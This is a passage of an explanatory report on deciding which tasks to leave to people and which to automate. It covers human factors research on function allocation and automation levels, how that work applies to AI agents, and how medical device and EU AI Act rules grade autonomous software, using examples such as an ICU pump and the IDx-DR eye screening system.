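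Acting on public repugnance would also favour some workers over others. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* reports that the occupations the public wants to protect tend to pay more and disproportionately employ white and female workers. Friis and Riley conclude that resistance could worsen economic and racial inequality while partly reducing inequality between men and women.

Still, the public's list resembles the philosophers' list. Therapists, clergy and administrative law judges rank high among the jobs that respondents found it repugnant to automate, and Weizenbaum or Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would keep much of their work with people. This agreement weakly supports the view that such work should stay with people. Few respondents can have read the arguments, and many held their position even when asked to imagine a better and cheaper machine. But philosophers often start from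 the same intuitions that the survey measured, so the agreement may only show that those intuitions are widespread.

The disagreements are more informative. Athletes score 5.52 on the seven-point repugnance scale, close to judges, and none of the arguments about responsibility or mercy explains why. This is probably because a race is meant to find out which person is fastest, so a machine cannot run it on anyone's behalf. The result for fraud examiners is harder to explain. Their work has fairly clear standards, and a perfect examiner would avoid the mistakes that hurt innocent people, so the public's reluctance looks more like the bias that Woods describes. Surveys like these are also poorly suited to finding out what people think about the task that Moor's argument most firmly reserves for people. Setting the threshold in a bail system or the priorities for a transplant list is nobody's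 whole occupation, and most people never do it in everyday life.

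## How do human factors engineers divide work between people and machines?

Philosophical objections to automation usually concern a whole task, such as judging a defendant or nursing the sick. Human factors engineers break a task into steps and decide whether a person or a machine should do each one, a process they call function allocation. They also study the person who does the remaining steps, because a division of work that seems sensible in theory can leave that person bored, confused or out of practice.

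For example, a patient in intensive care has sepsis, a reaction to infection that can make blood pressure collapse. A pump delivers norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. The hospital wants an alarm system that detects dangerous falls in pressure, and has to decide how much of the response to leave to the nurse.

### The Fitts list

Function allocation began as a field in 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control for the US National Research Council. The report contains eleven statements about what people and "present-day machines" each appeared to do better. People appeared to be better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information for a long time, reasoning from cases to general rules, and using judgement. Machines appeared to be better at responding quickly and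 with great force, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once.

Taken literally, the list assigns each function to whichever side does it better. In intensive care, the machine would read the patient's pressure every second, because it never tires. The nurse would decide whether the patient is really deteriorating, because that takes judgement.

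The human column gets shorter as machines improve. By 2011, computers could beat people at chess and, under some conditions, at recognising faces and reading lips (de Winter and Dodou, 2011, *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*). Language models can now also recall facts and improvise in writing, and the choice-of-law experiment casts some doubt even on the human advantage in judgement. Fitts himself argued in 1962 that anyone who understood how a person performs a function should be able to build a machine that performs it as well or better, which would mean that the human column lists only what psychologists have not yet explained.

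De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory, which predicts that people will automate the functions that machines perform better. They may well be right, but a hospital needs to know whether it should follow that pattern. If it treats the list as advice, it will judge whether automation is appropriate by capability alone.

Fitts and his nine co-authors did not intend this. They warned in the same report that pilots who relied too much on the autopilot might lose their skill in manual control. They also urged great caution in assuming that people could take over from a complex machine when it broke down.

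### Ten levels of automation

The Fitts list gives a whole function to one side or the other. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, needed a finer division, because they were studying underwater vehicles that work partly by themselves while a person supervises from a distance. Later researchers standardised their ten levels of automation roughly as follows:

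1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
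9. It acts, and informs the person only if its program selects the event for reporting.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

Levels 1 to 5 keep a human in the loop, levels 6 and 7 keep one on the loop, and at the highest levels the person has little or no part.

The step from level 5 to level 6 reverses what happens when the person doesn't respond. If the nurse is busy with another patient, a pump at level 5 leaves the dose unchanged, while a pump at level 6 raises it.

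Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than he expected. A single number describes many systems poorly. An ordinary hospital monitor, for instance, collects readings on its own but leaves every decision to the staff, so it is near the top of the scale for gathering information and at the bottom for making decisions.

### A level for each stage

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) dealt with this problem in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. They divided a task into four stages and let the designer choose a level of automation for each. The hospital's options might look like this:

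| Stage | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The monitor displays every reading | The monitor displays only abnormal readings |
| Analysing it | The monitor plots the last hour's blood pressure | The monitor estimates the chance of a collapse within ten minutes, and its likely cause |
| Choosing an action | The system lists options, such as more norepinephrine, fluids or a call to the doctor | The system selects one dose |
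| Acting | The nurse sets the pump | The pump changes its own dose |

The levels can vary almost independently. A hospital could automate the diagnosis completely and leave the treatment to a doctor, or do the reverse. Slides hosted by NASA make similar distinctions for a system that helps pilots avoid collisions. A cockpit display can show all nearby aircraft or only the most threatening one, and it can show the pilot a choice between climbing and turning or only an instruction to climb.

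The designer picks a provisional level for each stage and then tests the choice against two sets of criteria, revising it after each. The primary criteria are effects on the person's performance:

- Mental workload. A good alarm saves the nurse from watching a screen, but one that often sounds for no reason adds work.
- Situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next. A filtered display may hide a reading that is still normal but has been drifting for hours.
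- Complacency. Nurses may stop checking a system that has been right for months, and automation bias may lead them to accept its suggestions against other evidence.
- Skill. Nurses who never adjust the dose may forget how patients respond to it.

Suppose the hospital began with high automation at all four stages. The self-adjusting pump would spare the nurse many small corrections, but making those corrections teaches the nurse how much support the patient needs. The primary criteria therefore favour less automation in the last two stages.

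The secondary criteria are how reliable the automation is and how serious its errors would be. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens accept high automation of gathering and analysing information if the system is reliable. They would reserve high automation of choosing and acting mainly for decisions with little at stake or no time for a person to respond.

Sheridan and Parasuraman suggested that designers make the final choice by calculating whether the benefits of automation outweigh the expected harm from its failures. As an example with invented figures, suppose one pump recommends doses and another changes them itself. The second pump responds faster, so it prevents one extra serious injury in every 1,000 episodes of low blood pressure. Both pumps misjudge the same fraction *f* of episodes, perhaps because a kinked tube gives a false reading. Nurses catch 90% of the bad recommendations but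 only 60% of the bad dose changes, and every error they miss injures a patient.

The self-adjusting pump then causes 0.3 × *f* more injuries per episode and prevents 0.001, so it is safer overall only if *f* is below about 1 in 300. Over 10,000 episodes, it would result in 7 fewer injuries than the pump that only recommends if its error rate were 1 in 1,000, but 20 more if its error rate were 1 in 100. Engineers could measure *f* by testing the pump alone, but they would have to test it with nurses to measure the 90% and the 60%.

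### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic account of why people are so poor at taking over when automated systems fail. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) deals mainly with industrial plants, with some examples from flight decks. Designers often regarded operators as unreliable and automated as much of the job as they could, which left operators with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate. Operators also had to check that the machine was working properly, even though it was installed because it did the job better than they did.

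Taking over from a machine is difficult partly because unused skills decay. An experienced operator can bring a chemical process to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After years of only monitoring the process, the experienced operator may control it like a novice. This decay matters because people usually take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

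Operators also need to know what state the process is in. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants would come to the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over from a failed automatic system may have to act before learning this.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Even highly motivated people can pay attention to a display on which little happens for only about half an hour. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. When a computer weighs more information than the operator can, and does so faster, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. But if the computer is there because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail.

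People who no longer control a process lose the awareness and skill they need to take over when the automation fails. Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, suddenly flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft, and it fell into the sea. Researchers often cite the crash as an example of the problem, although the unreliable instruments also confused the crew.

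Bainbridge points out that automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If the patient in intensive care starts to bleed internally, a self-adjusting pump keeps raising the dose to hold the blood pressure steady. The reading stays normal until the drug can no longer compensate, and then the pressure collapses. A nurse raising the dose by hand for the fifth time in an hour would probably wonder why it was needed.

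This does not prove that a nurse has to set the pump. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems monitor for unusual changes themselves and fail obviously, so the hospital could add an alarm for a rapidly rising dose. She also suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She thinks engineers should not build a process that can fail within seconds if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. Operators of the most reliable systems get the least practice, so they may need the most training.

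### What do experiments find?

Bainbridge's argument draws on scattered studies and observations, including one of a plant where operators switched to manual control on night shifts unless managers were present. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested a more precise version in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system had a higher degree of automation if it did more within a stage or extended to later stages.

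Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each one. They then computed a rank correlation, which is +1 if a measure always rises with the degree of automation and −1 if it always falls. These are the averages:

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
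| Performance after it breaks down completely | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally helped while it worked and hurt when it failed. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls farther. They found no intermediate degree of automation that delivered the benefits without the risk. The effect on situation awareness was less consistent than the average suggests. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and improved in two.

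The drawbacks grew most sharply between the second stage and the third, when the machine goes from analysing the situation to choosing what to do. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, more automation was associated with better routine performance (a correlation of +0.68) and worse performance after a breakdown (−0.90). Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation. They therefore advise designers who worry about breakdowns to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

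The advice is sensible, but the −0.90 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, with correlations of about −0.82 and −1. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. The correlations are based on ranks, so they show how consistently performance fell, not by how much. The breakdowns were total, so participants had to do the whole task by hand. A faulty language model is more likely to keep working and produce a plausible wrong answer, which its user first has to notice.

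For the hospital, these findings favour a system that analyses the patient's condition in detail but leaves the choice of dose to the nurse. But a fast and very reliable pump could still prevent more injuries than the nurse's loss of awareness would cause.

### Does automation leave the rest of the job unchanged?

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject the idea of dividing a fixed set of functions between people and machines. MABA-MABA, short for "men are better at, machines are better at", is a nickname for the Fitts list. They argue that the important effects of automation are qualitative. When a machine takes over part of a job, people change how they do the rest, and new tasks appear that the designer did not list.

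The self-adjusting pump would spare the nurse from changing doses, but the nurse would have to learn the pump's modes, work out why it had changed a dose and decide when to switch it off. The hospital might also respond to the lighter workload by giving each nurse more patients. The nurse might then catch fewer than 60% of the pump's errors, and the earlier calculation would no longer apply.

Dekker and Woods think designers should ask how people and machines can get along together instead of who does what. Some critics suspect that human factors itself makes things worse. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) looks for examples in the field of what Bainbridge called an irony, a solution that expands the problem.

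Defenders of function allocation reply that a designer still has to decide what the machine will do. De Winter and Dodou complain that theories of cooperation are hard to test and do not explicitly settle whether to automate a function. They cite Gavan Lintern, who thinks researchers cannot abandon function allocation if they want to work with engineers. They also cite Sheridan, who notes that nobody has yet defined human–machine cooperation in useful terms.

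Researchers have a similar dispute about levels of automation. David Kaber of North Carolina State University opened a special issue of a human factors journal by questioning the assumptions behind these levels, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. In a response to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experimental data can predict performance in a reasonably complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and prefer to derive design principles from observing particular complex settings. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, answers that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others can meet some of Kaber's concerns about its usefulness in design.

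The meta-analysis partly supports Wickens. The degree of automation correlated with performance across 18 experiments on different tasks, which probably would not have happened if automation's effects were too specific to each workplace for any general scale to capture. But experiments usually change only the automation and keep the rest of the participant's job the same, and Dekker and Woods deny that this happens at work. The hospital can reasonably use stages and levels to choose a first design, provided it then watches how nurses use the system and is willing to change the design.

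### Applying the method to AI agents

Researchers still test the idea behind Fitts' list. In *Fitts' List Revisited*, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide control of position and force between a person and a robot working on the same physical task. Frameworks for AI agents that act on a computer, such as the Agent Delegability Index, the Human Agency Scale and HAIF, draw more on the ten levels than on Fitts' list.

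Like the method of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, HAIF gives a system less autonomy when its errors would have more serious consequences. HAIF also allows a system more autonomy if it has performed well, which addresses an old complaint that the Fitts list permanently assigns each function to either people or machines.

But all three frameworks rate a whole task on a single scale, so they don't distinguish between its stages. Suppose one agent summarises a loan applicant's finances for a bank officer who then decides, and another recommends approval for the officer to confirm. Both might rank as partial delegation on the index. But the second agent moves from analysing to choosing, which is where the meta-analysis found that the drawbacks of automation increase most.

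The distinction is also harder to draw for language models than for cockpit displays. A summary that mentions an applicant's two missed payments but omits ten years of punctual ones nearly determines the officer's decision, even without a recommendation. A designer who relies on the four stages would have to check whether an officer who read only the summary could reach a different conclusion.

Bainbridge's ironies also apply to AI agents. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* relates them to office work that agents do while a person monitors and may step in. The parallel is close for skill and attention. A lawyer who only reviews an agent's contracts will get less practice at drafting, and may read the hundredth contract less carefully than the first.

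The comparison between plant operation and office work is weaker for speed. A plant operator may have seconds to prevent an explosion, but a lawyer can usually put an unsigned contract aside until the next day. An AI agent that sends payments or deletes files is more like the plant, because its errors may take effect before anyone has reviewed them. For reversible written work, the main difficulty is that careful checking can take up most of the time the agent saved.

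### What can function allocation decide?

Function allocation works well for deciding where in a task a person can contribute and what that person needs to do so. The hospital can use it to choose which readings to display, whether the pump should wait for approval and how often nurses should practise setting doses by hand. The hospital can also use it to reject arrangements that only look safe, such as having one nurse approve dose changes for twenty patients. Bainbridge's analysis gives good reason to expect that many of those approvals would be careless.

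Other questions fall outside the method, such as how sensitive the alarm should be. Engineers can estimate how many collapses each setting would catch and how many false alarms it would cause, but choosing a setting, like choosing a bail threshold, means ranking values, which Moor reserved for people.

The calculation also treats the patient only as someone who may be injured. The comparison of the two pumps counted a patient the machine harmed and a patient it failed to save as equal losses. It gave no weight to whether patients had agreed to automatic dosing or whether a family could challenge a decision afterwards. Bainbridge mentions that the public will not accept high-risk systems without a human component, but she treats this as a constraint on designers and does not examine whether the public is right.

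The method's most serious omission is accountability. It keeps a nurse in the loop only if the nurse improves the result. A hospital might still want a named person to answer for each dose, even if that person made the results slightly worse. The hospital might also keep a nurse there mainly to take the blame for errors no one in that position could have caught. Meaningful human involvement requires information, time, skill and authority. Human factors engineers know a great deal about how to provide the first three, but their methods do not determine who should have the authority to decide or who should answer for the outcome.

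## How do medical device regulators treat software that acts without a clinician?

Hospitals can choose only among blood-pressure pumps that a regulator has let companies sell. Medical device regulators consider what could happen to patients if the software were wrong, and demand more evidence when the consequences could be worse. They rarely consider whether a task should stay with a person.

Medical device regulators grade each product by its intended purpose, the use that its manufacturer states or promotes, because most harm from software comes from what people do with its output. Suppose a model wrongly rates a cancerous mole as harmless. A dermatologist who treats the rating as one clue among many may still catch the cancer, but someone who reads it at home may never see a doctor.

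### One model, three categories

Many regulators start from IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). IMDRF, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, is a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. Its framework has four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest):

| What the software does | Critical situation | Serious situation | Non-serious situation |
|---|---|---|---|
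| Treats the patient or makes a diagnosis | IV | III | II |
| Drives clinical management | III | II | I |
| Informs clinical management | II | I | I |

A situation is critical if accurate or timely care is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. It is serious if accuracy matters a great deal, for example to avoid an unnecessary biopsy, but there is normally time to notice a mistake. Software treats or diagnoses if its output leads to action immediately or soon. It drives clinical management if it guides the next test or treatment, and informs clinical management if it leads to no immediate action.

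IMDRF gives two examples about skin cancer. Software that tracks a lesion's growth, to supplement what a doctor already knows, is in category III. Software that identifies the lesion as malignant or benign is in category IV. If a company sold the same model only to provide background information, that product would be in category II. The model would be equally accurate in all three products, so the category does not depend on its capability.

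IMDRF also treats a serious situation as critical when lay people use the software without professional support, which raises the category. But the top row puts software that acts alone in the same category as software that gives a doctor a diagnosis to act on. For example, a program that tells doctors which kind of stroke a patient has is already in category IV. The matrix therefore measures how much depends on the output, and only partly whether anyone checks it.

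### What did regulators add in 2025?

The 2014 categories do not take account of how transparent the software is, and they exclude software that controls hardware, such as the self-adjusting pump. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) covers both kinds of software and encourages manufacturers to describe how far a clinician can evaluate the software's logic. It also distinguishes software that adds to current practice from software that replaces it, and sets out four degrees of autonomy:

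- Autonomous: the output affects the next clinical action without anyone intervening.
- Conditionally autonomous: this happens only for some results. For example, the software files normal findings itself and sends abnormal ones to a clinician.
- Supervised: the output takes effect without approval, but a user watches and can stop it.
- Non-autonomous: a user considers the output when making a decision.

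Supervised software has a human on the loop, and non-autonomous software has a human in the loop. Conditionally autonomous software is easy to mistake for non-autonomous software. In one of IMDRF's worked examples, software searches health records for people who may have prediabetes. Clinicians review everyone it flags but are not told about patients who score below its threshold, so the decision not to investigate those patients is fully automated. IMDRF considers the risk fairly low because routine care offers other chances to notice the condition.

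Engineers have no agreed method for estimating how often software will fail. IMDRF therefore suggests that manufacturers assess risk by assuming a failure will happen and considering how much harm would follow. This is more cautious than Sheridan and Parasuraman's calculation, which relies on an estimated error rate.

The 2025 document sets no classes and leaves the 2014 matrix in place. It can help a regulator identify a product as autonomous, but the regulator still has to decide how to treat that product.

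### Rule 11 in the European Union

The European Union has binding classes. Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation sorts software as follows:

| Class | Software |
|---|---|
| III | Provides information for decisions that could cause death or an irreversible decline in health |
| IIb | Provides information for decisions that could cause a serious decline in health or lead to surgery, or monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger |
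| IIa | Provides information for other decisions about diagnosis or treatment, or monitors other bodily processes |
| I | All other software |

Manufacturers can generally certify class I software themselves. For software in class IIa or above, they need a notified body to assess the product. Notified bodies are independent organisations that governments designate for this purpose.

The wording of Rule 11 does not distinguish between software that decides and software that a doctor consults. EU guidance partly restores the distinction by mapping IMDRF's matrix onto the EU classes, with IIa as the minimum. The skin cancer model would be in class IIb if it aided the doctor and in class III if it made the diagnosis.

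Rule 22 deals more directly with machines that act. It puts a treatment device in class III if the device's own diagnostic function largely determines how it manages the patient, as in closed-loop systems and automated defibrillators. The self-adjusting pump would very probably be in class III.

The class also determines a product's status under the EU's AI Act. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, an AI medical device counts as high-risk if a notified body must assess it, which is the case for class IIa and above. An AI device in class I does not become high-risk under this rule.

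In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changing both the classes and their link to the AI Act. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, a Commission official said the new Rule 11 was meant to follow IMDRF's categories more closely, and admitted that putting a matrix into words is "very complicated".

Lawyers disagree about what effect the wording would have. The law firm Gleiss Lutz expects that software would generally be in class I, where almost none is today. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* says almost all of it would stay in class IIa or above. The disagreement may stem from the terms "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing", which the trade association COCIR calls too open to interpretation in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*. If class I is only the default, those terms could determine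 how many products are exceptions.

The Commission also proposed to move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act. The Act's high-risk requirements, which include human oversight, would then apply to devices only if a later EU measure extended them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. The European Parliament backed the move by a large majority on 26 March 2026, Medical Device Network reports, but many legislative steps remained. The change would leave device law as the main safeguard for patients diagnosed by software.

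### The American exemption for advice that a clinician can check

In the United States, some software escapes device regulation altogether because a clinician can check its advice. Under a law that Congress passed in 2016, a software function is not a medical device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or body sensors.
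2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional or gives one recommendations.
4. It enables the professional to review independently the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

Software that advises patients directly fails the third criterion, so software that acts without a clinician does not qualify. Software that does qualify can go on sale without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so the clinician in effect does the checking that the regulator would otherwise do.

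The FDA updated its interpretation of these criteria in January 2026 without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual given the extent of the changes. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the updates as incremental.

According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that gives a single answer still fails the third criterion, because it directs the professional's judgement. The most important change is that the agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program may recommend one specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

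Such software chooses for the doctor, and Onnasch and colleagues found that the drawbacks of automation grow most at this step. When the software recommends only one antibiotic, the doctor also cannot tell from the recommendation alone whether the software was right to rule out the others.

The FDA remains strict about urgent decisions. It reasons that a clinician in a hurry has too little time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that automation bias increases under time pressure. Software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease may therefore avoid regulation, but a version that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours is a device, as is an alarm that analyses a patient's records to detect sepsis.

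*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA has not defined "time-critical", and regulators can disagree about which decisions qualify. IMDRF assumes that treatment is not normally time-critical when software calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin dose. At a town hall in March 2026, an FDA official described the same calculation in almost the same words but concluded that it supports a time-critical decision (transcript, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026).

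### Can a clinician review reasoning that nobody can follow?

The FDA recommends that manufacturers describe the software's inputs, its general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. It also recommends showing the clinician relevant facts about the patient and noting any missing data. A company could provide most of this for a model whose inner workings nobody understands. At the town hall, an official confirmed that software built on a large language model may pass the test if it lets a professional review the basis for its recommendations.

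Suppose a language model recommends that a patient stop taking a blood thinner, citing a recent bleed and a passage in a clinical guideline. The doctor can check that the bleed happened and that the passage applies. If both are true, the recommendation has good support, even if the model reached it some other way. A doctor can therefore review a recommendation without knowing how the model produced it, provided the stated reasons are enough to support it.

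The greater danger is that the model leaves out an important reason. For example, stopping the drug could cause a stroke if the patient has a mechanical heart valve. A doctor who checks only the stated reasons will miss the valve if the model doesn't mention it, and reading the whole record to find it would mean repeating much of the task.

Other models produce outputs without reasons that a doctor could check. A risk score might combine hundreds of variables in a way that matches no guideline, so the doctor can judge it only by its performance in validation studies. Strong performance is a good reason to rely on the score, but the fourth criterion is supposed to ensure that doctors do not rely primarily on the software. The test therefore works only when a clinician can verify the advice from other sources in the time available.

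The exemption also depends on what the software is intended to enable, not on what clinicians do with it. The FDA may request information about usability testing, but it has no specific recommendations on what testing would show that a product passes. A company could therefore sell exempt software without anyone having measured how often doctors catch its errors. The earlier comparison of the two pumps depended on that measurement.

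In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on how to regulate devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). An FDA pilot already lets some of these devices reach patients before their makers have proved them safe, according to Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026).

### The first autonomous diagnosis

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in the United States to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images. It checks for retinal damage from diabetes, which can cause blindness and often has no early symptoms. People with diabetes need regular eye examinations, but many miss them. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes. If the software detects more than mild disease, it refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise it recommends another test in twelve months.

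Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company behind the system, and his colleagues tested it at ten primary care sites on 900 people with diabetes and no known history of diabetic eye disease. The camera operators had no experience of photographing eyes and received about four hours of training. Specialist photographers took more detailed images, which an independent reading centre graded as the reference standard. Under targets set before the trial, the system had to detect more than 85% of people with the disease (sensitivity) and clear more than 82.5% of people without it (specificity).

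The researchers could fully analyse the results of 819 participants:

| | More than mild disease | Mild or no disease |
|---|---|---|
| System referred the patient | 173 | 65 |
| System cleared the patient | 25 | 556 |

Sensitivity was 87.4% and specificity was 89.5%. The researchers had deliberately recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes, and after they adjusted for this, the figures were 87.2% and 90.7%.

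The two kinds of error have different consequences. A specialist will examine the 65 people the system referred unnecessarily, and can correct the mistake. But 25 of the 581 people it cleared, about 4%, had the disease, and they might not find out until the next test. That delay is easier to accept for a disease that usually progresses slowly than for a stroke.

The FDA's limits on use reflect this. The original authorisation covered people aged 22 or over who had diabetes and no previous diagnosis of diabetic eye disease, and it required clinics to use one particular camera. Clinics should not use the system for people with symptoms such as persistent blurred vision, or for pregnant patients, whose disease can progress quickly. The system also checks for only one disease, whereas an eye specialist might notice glaucoma.

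The authorisation did not determine who is liable for a missed case. The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, says it accepts liability for the system's diagnoses when clinics use it as authorised, and it carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association also holds that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for misdiagnoses. This gives patients someone to pursue for compensation, although it rests on a company's promise and a professional body's policy. If a company sells a model as a tool that advises doctors, the doctor who acts on the advice usually bears more of the legal risk. Companies therefore have an incentive to keep a doctor nominally in charge.

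### Which autonomous systems can clinics use now?

Autonomous diagnosis has spread slowly. The FDA cleared two more systems for diabetic eye disease, EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. In Europe, ChestLink obtained a class IIb certificate in 2022 to report chest X-rays without abnormalities. Vara obtained European certification in September 2026 to report normal breast screens without direct review by a radiologist, according to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026). In each case, the software makes the final decision only for people it classifies as healthy, or healthy enough to wait, and refers everyone else to a specialist.

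Some machines have treated patients without a clinician for much longer. Automated defibrillators decide whether to deliver a shock, and since 2016 the FDA has approved insulin pumps that automatically adjust the background dose using a glucose sensor. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's exception for urgent decisions covers both, because a bystander cannot wait for a cardiologist and no clinician can adjust a patient's insulin every few minutes all night.

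Other products sound autonomous but still rely on a clinician. Blake reports that AI can now triage 14 conditions from one CT scan, but triage only changes which scans a radiologist reads first. PathAI's AISight Dx has FDA clearance for "primary diagnosis", which means pathologists may use it to make their diagnoses from digital slides.

### What does this approach leave out?

Grading software by its use has two strengths. Scrutiny increases with the harm an error could do, and a company has to show that its product works for a particular task. The eye-disease trial, for example, tested the system in ordinary clinics with newly trained staff.

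Such evidence is rare, however. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that of 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised, only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Even the eye-disease trial measured agreement with a reading centre rather than whether fewer people went blind.

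Regulators' approach also depends on what companies say their software is for. A general-purpose chatbot is usually not a medical device if its maker does not offer it for medical use, even if many people ask it for a diagnosis.

Device rules could in principle take account of lost skill, since a doctor who can no longer recognise a disease may injure patients. In 2014 IMDRF warned that users who over-rely on software may stop questioning its errors, but it left manufacturers to manage this and did not factor it into the software's risk category. IMDRF's long 2025 list of questions about risk covers alarm fatigue and single points of failure, but not whether clinicians will lose skills.

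A regulator would find it difficult to add that question to the review of a single product. Skill declines over years, probably because many products combine to erode it, and the software may not have been used on the patient who is harmed. The effect also depends on whose work the software replaces. Primary care clinics that start using the eye-disease system may lose little skill, because many of them did not perform this examination before. A hospital whose trainee radiologists no longer see normal X-rays might lose more. Regulators could require companies to track clinicians' unaided performance after a product goes on sale, but hospitals and medical schools are better placed to do so.

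IMDRF's matrix, Rule 11 and the American criteria do not include a patient's wish to see a person. A diabetic patient might want to hear from a doctor that their eyes are healthy, and even an error-free system would not satisfy that wish. Regulators can reasonably reply that they permit a product without requiring any clinic to use it. But if a clinic adopts the system and stops offering human examinations because they cost more, its patients lose the choice without any regulator having considered whether they should.

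## How do AI laws decide which uses are high-risk?

Device rules cover only products with a medical purpose, but AI laws apply similar grading to decisions about jobs, loans, school places and asylum. The most detailed is the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. Like device law, it classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, so the same model can be high-risk in one product and almost unregulated in another.

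The EU AI Act prohibits a few practices and labels a longer list of uses high-risk. A company may still sell a high-risk system if the system meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight, and an employer or public authority may then use it.

### Prohibited uses and high-risk uses

Article 5 lists the practices that are prohibited whatever safeguards are in place, including some forms of social scoring, several kinds of manipulation, and building face-recognition databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet. The EU added more such prohibitions in 2026, which have applied since 2 December, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing updated in October 2026.

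Emotion recognition can be prohibited or high-risk, depending on where and why people use it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), software that infers workers' feelings from their faces or voices is generally prohibited, but it is high-risk if the employer uses it for medical or safety reasons. Similar software that a shop uses on its customers is also high-risk. Software that infers a mood from the content of a typed message does not count as emotion recognition, because typed words are not biometric data.

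The Commission published these draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 to help companies classify their systems. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission said it would adopt a final version by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have published one by early December.

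Most of the prohibitions in Article 5 depend on what the software is used for, so a banned use stays banned even if a person does part of the work. One prohibition comes closer to reserving a task for people. It bans using only someone's profile or personality traits to predict whether they will commit a crime, but it allows software to support a human assessment that is already based on objective facts linked to a crime.

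A high-risk system can still be unlawful under other laws. The Act lists lie detectors for questioning migrants as high-risk, but only where other EU or national law permits them. The label therefore determines which of the Act's duties apply, not whether anyone should use the system.

### The eight areas of Annex III

A system can become high-risk in two ways. It may be part of a product that already needs outside assessment, as many medical devices do, or it may have one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Annex III covers eight areas, but only particular uses within each:

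| Area | A high-risk use | A related use that is not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Finding a suspect's face in recorded street-camera footage | Checking a traveller's face against their own passport |
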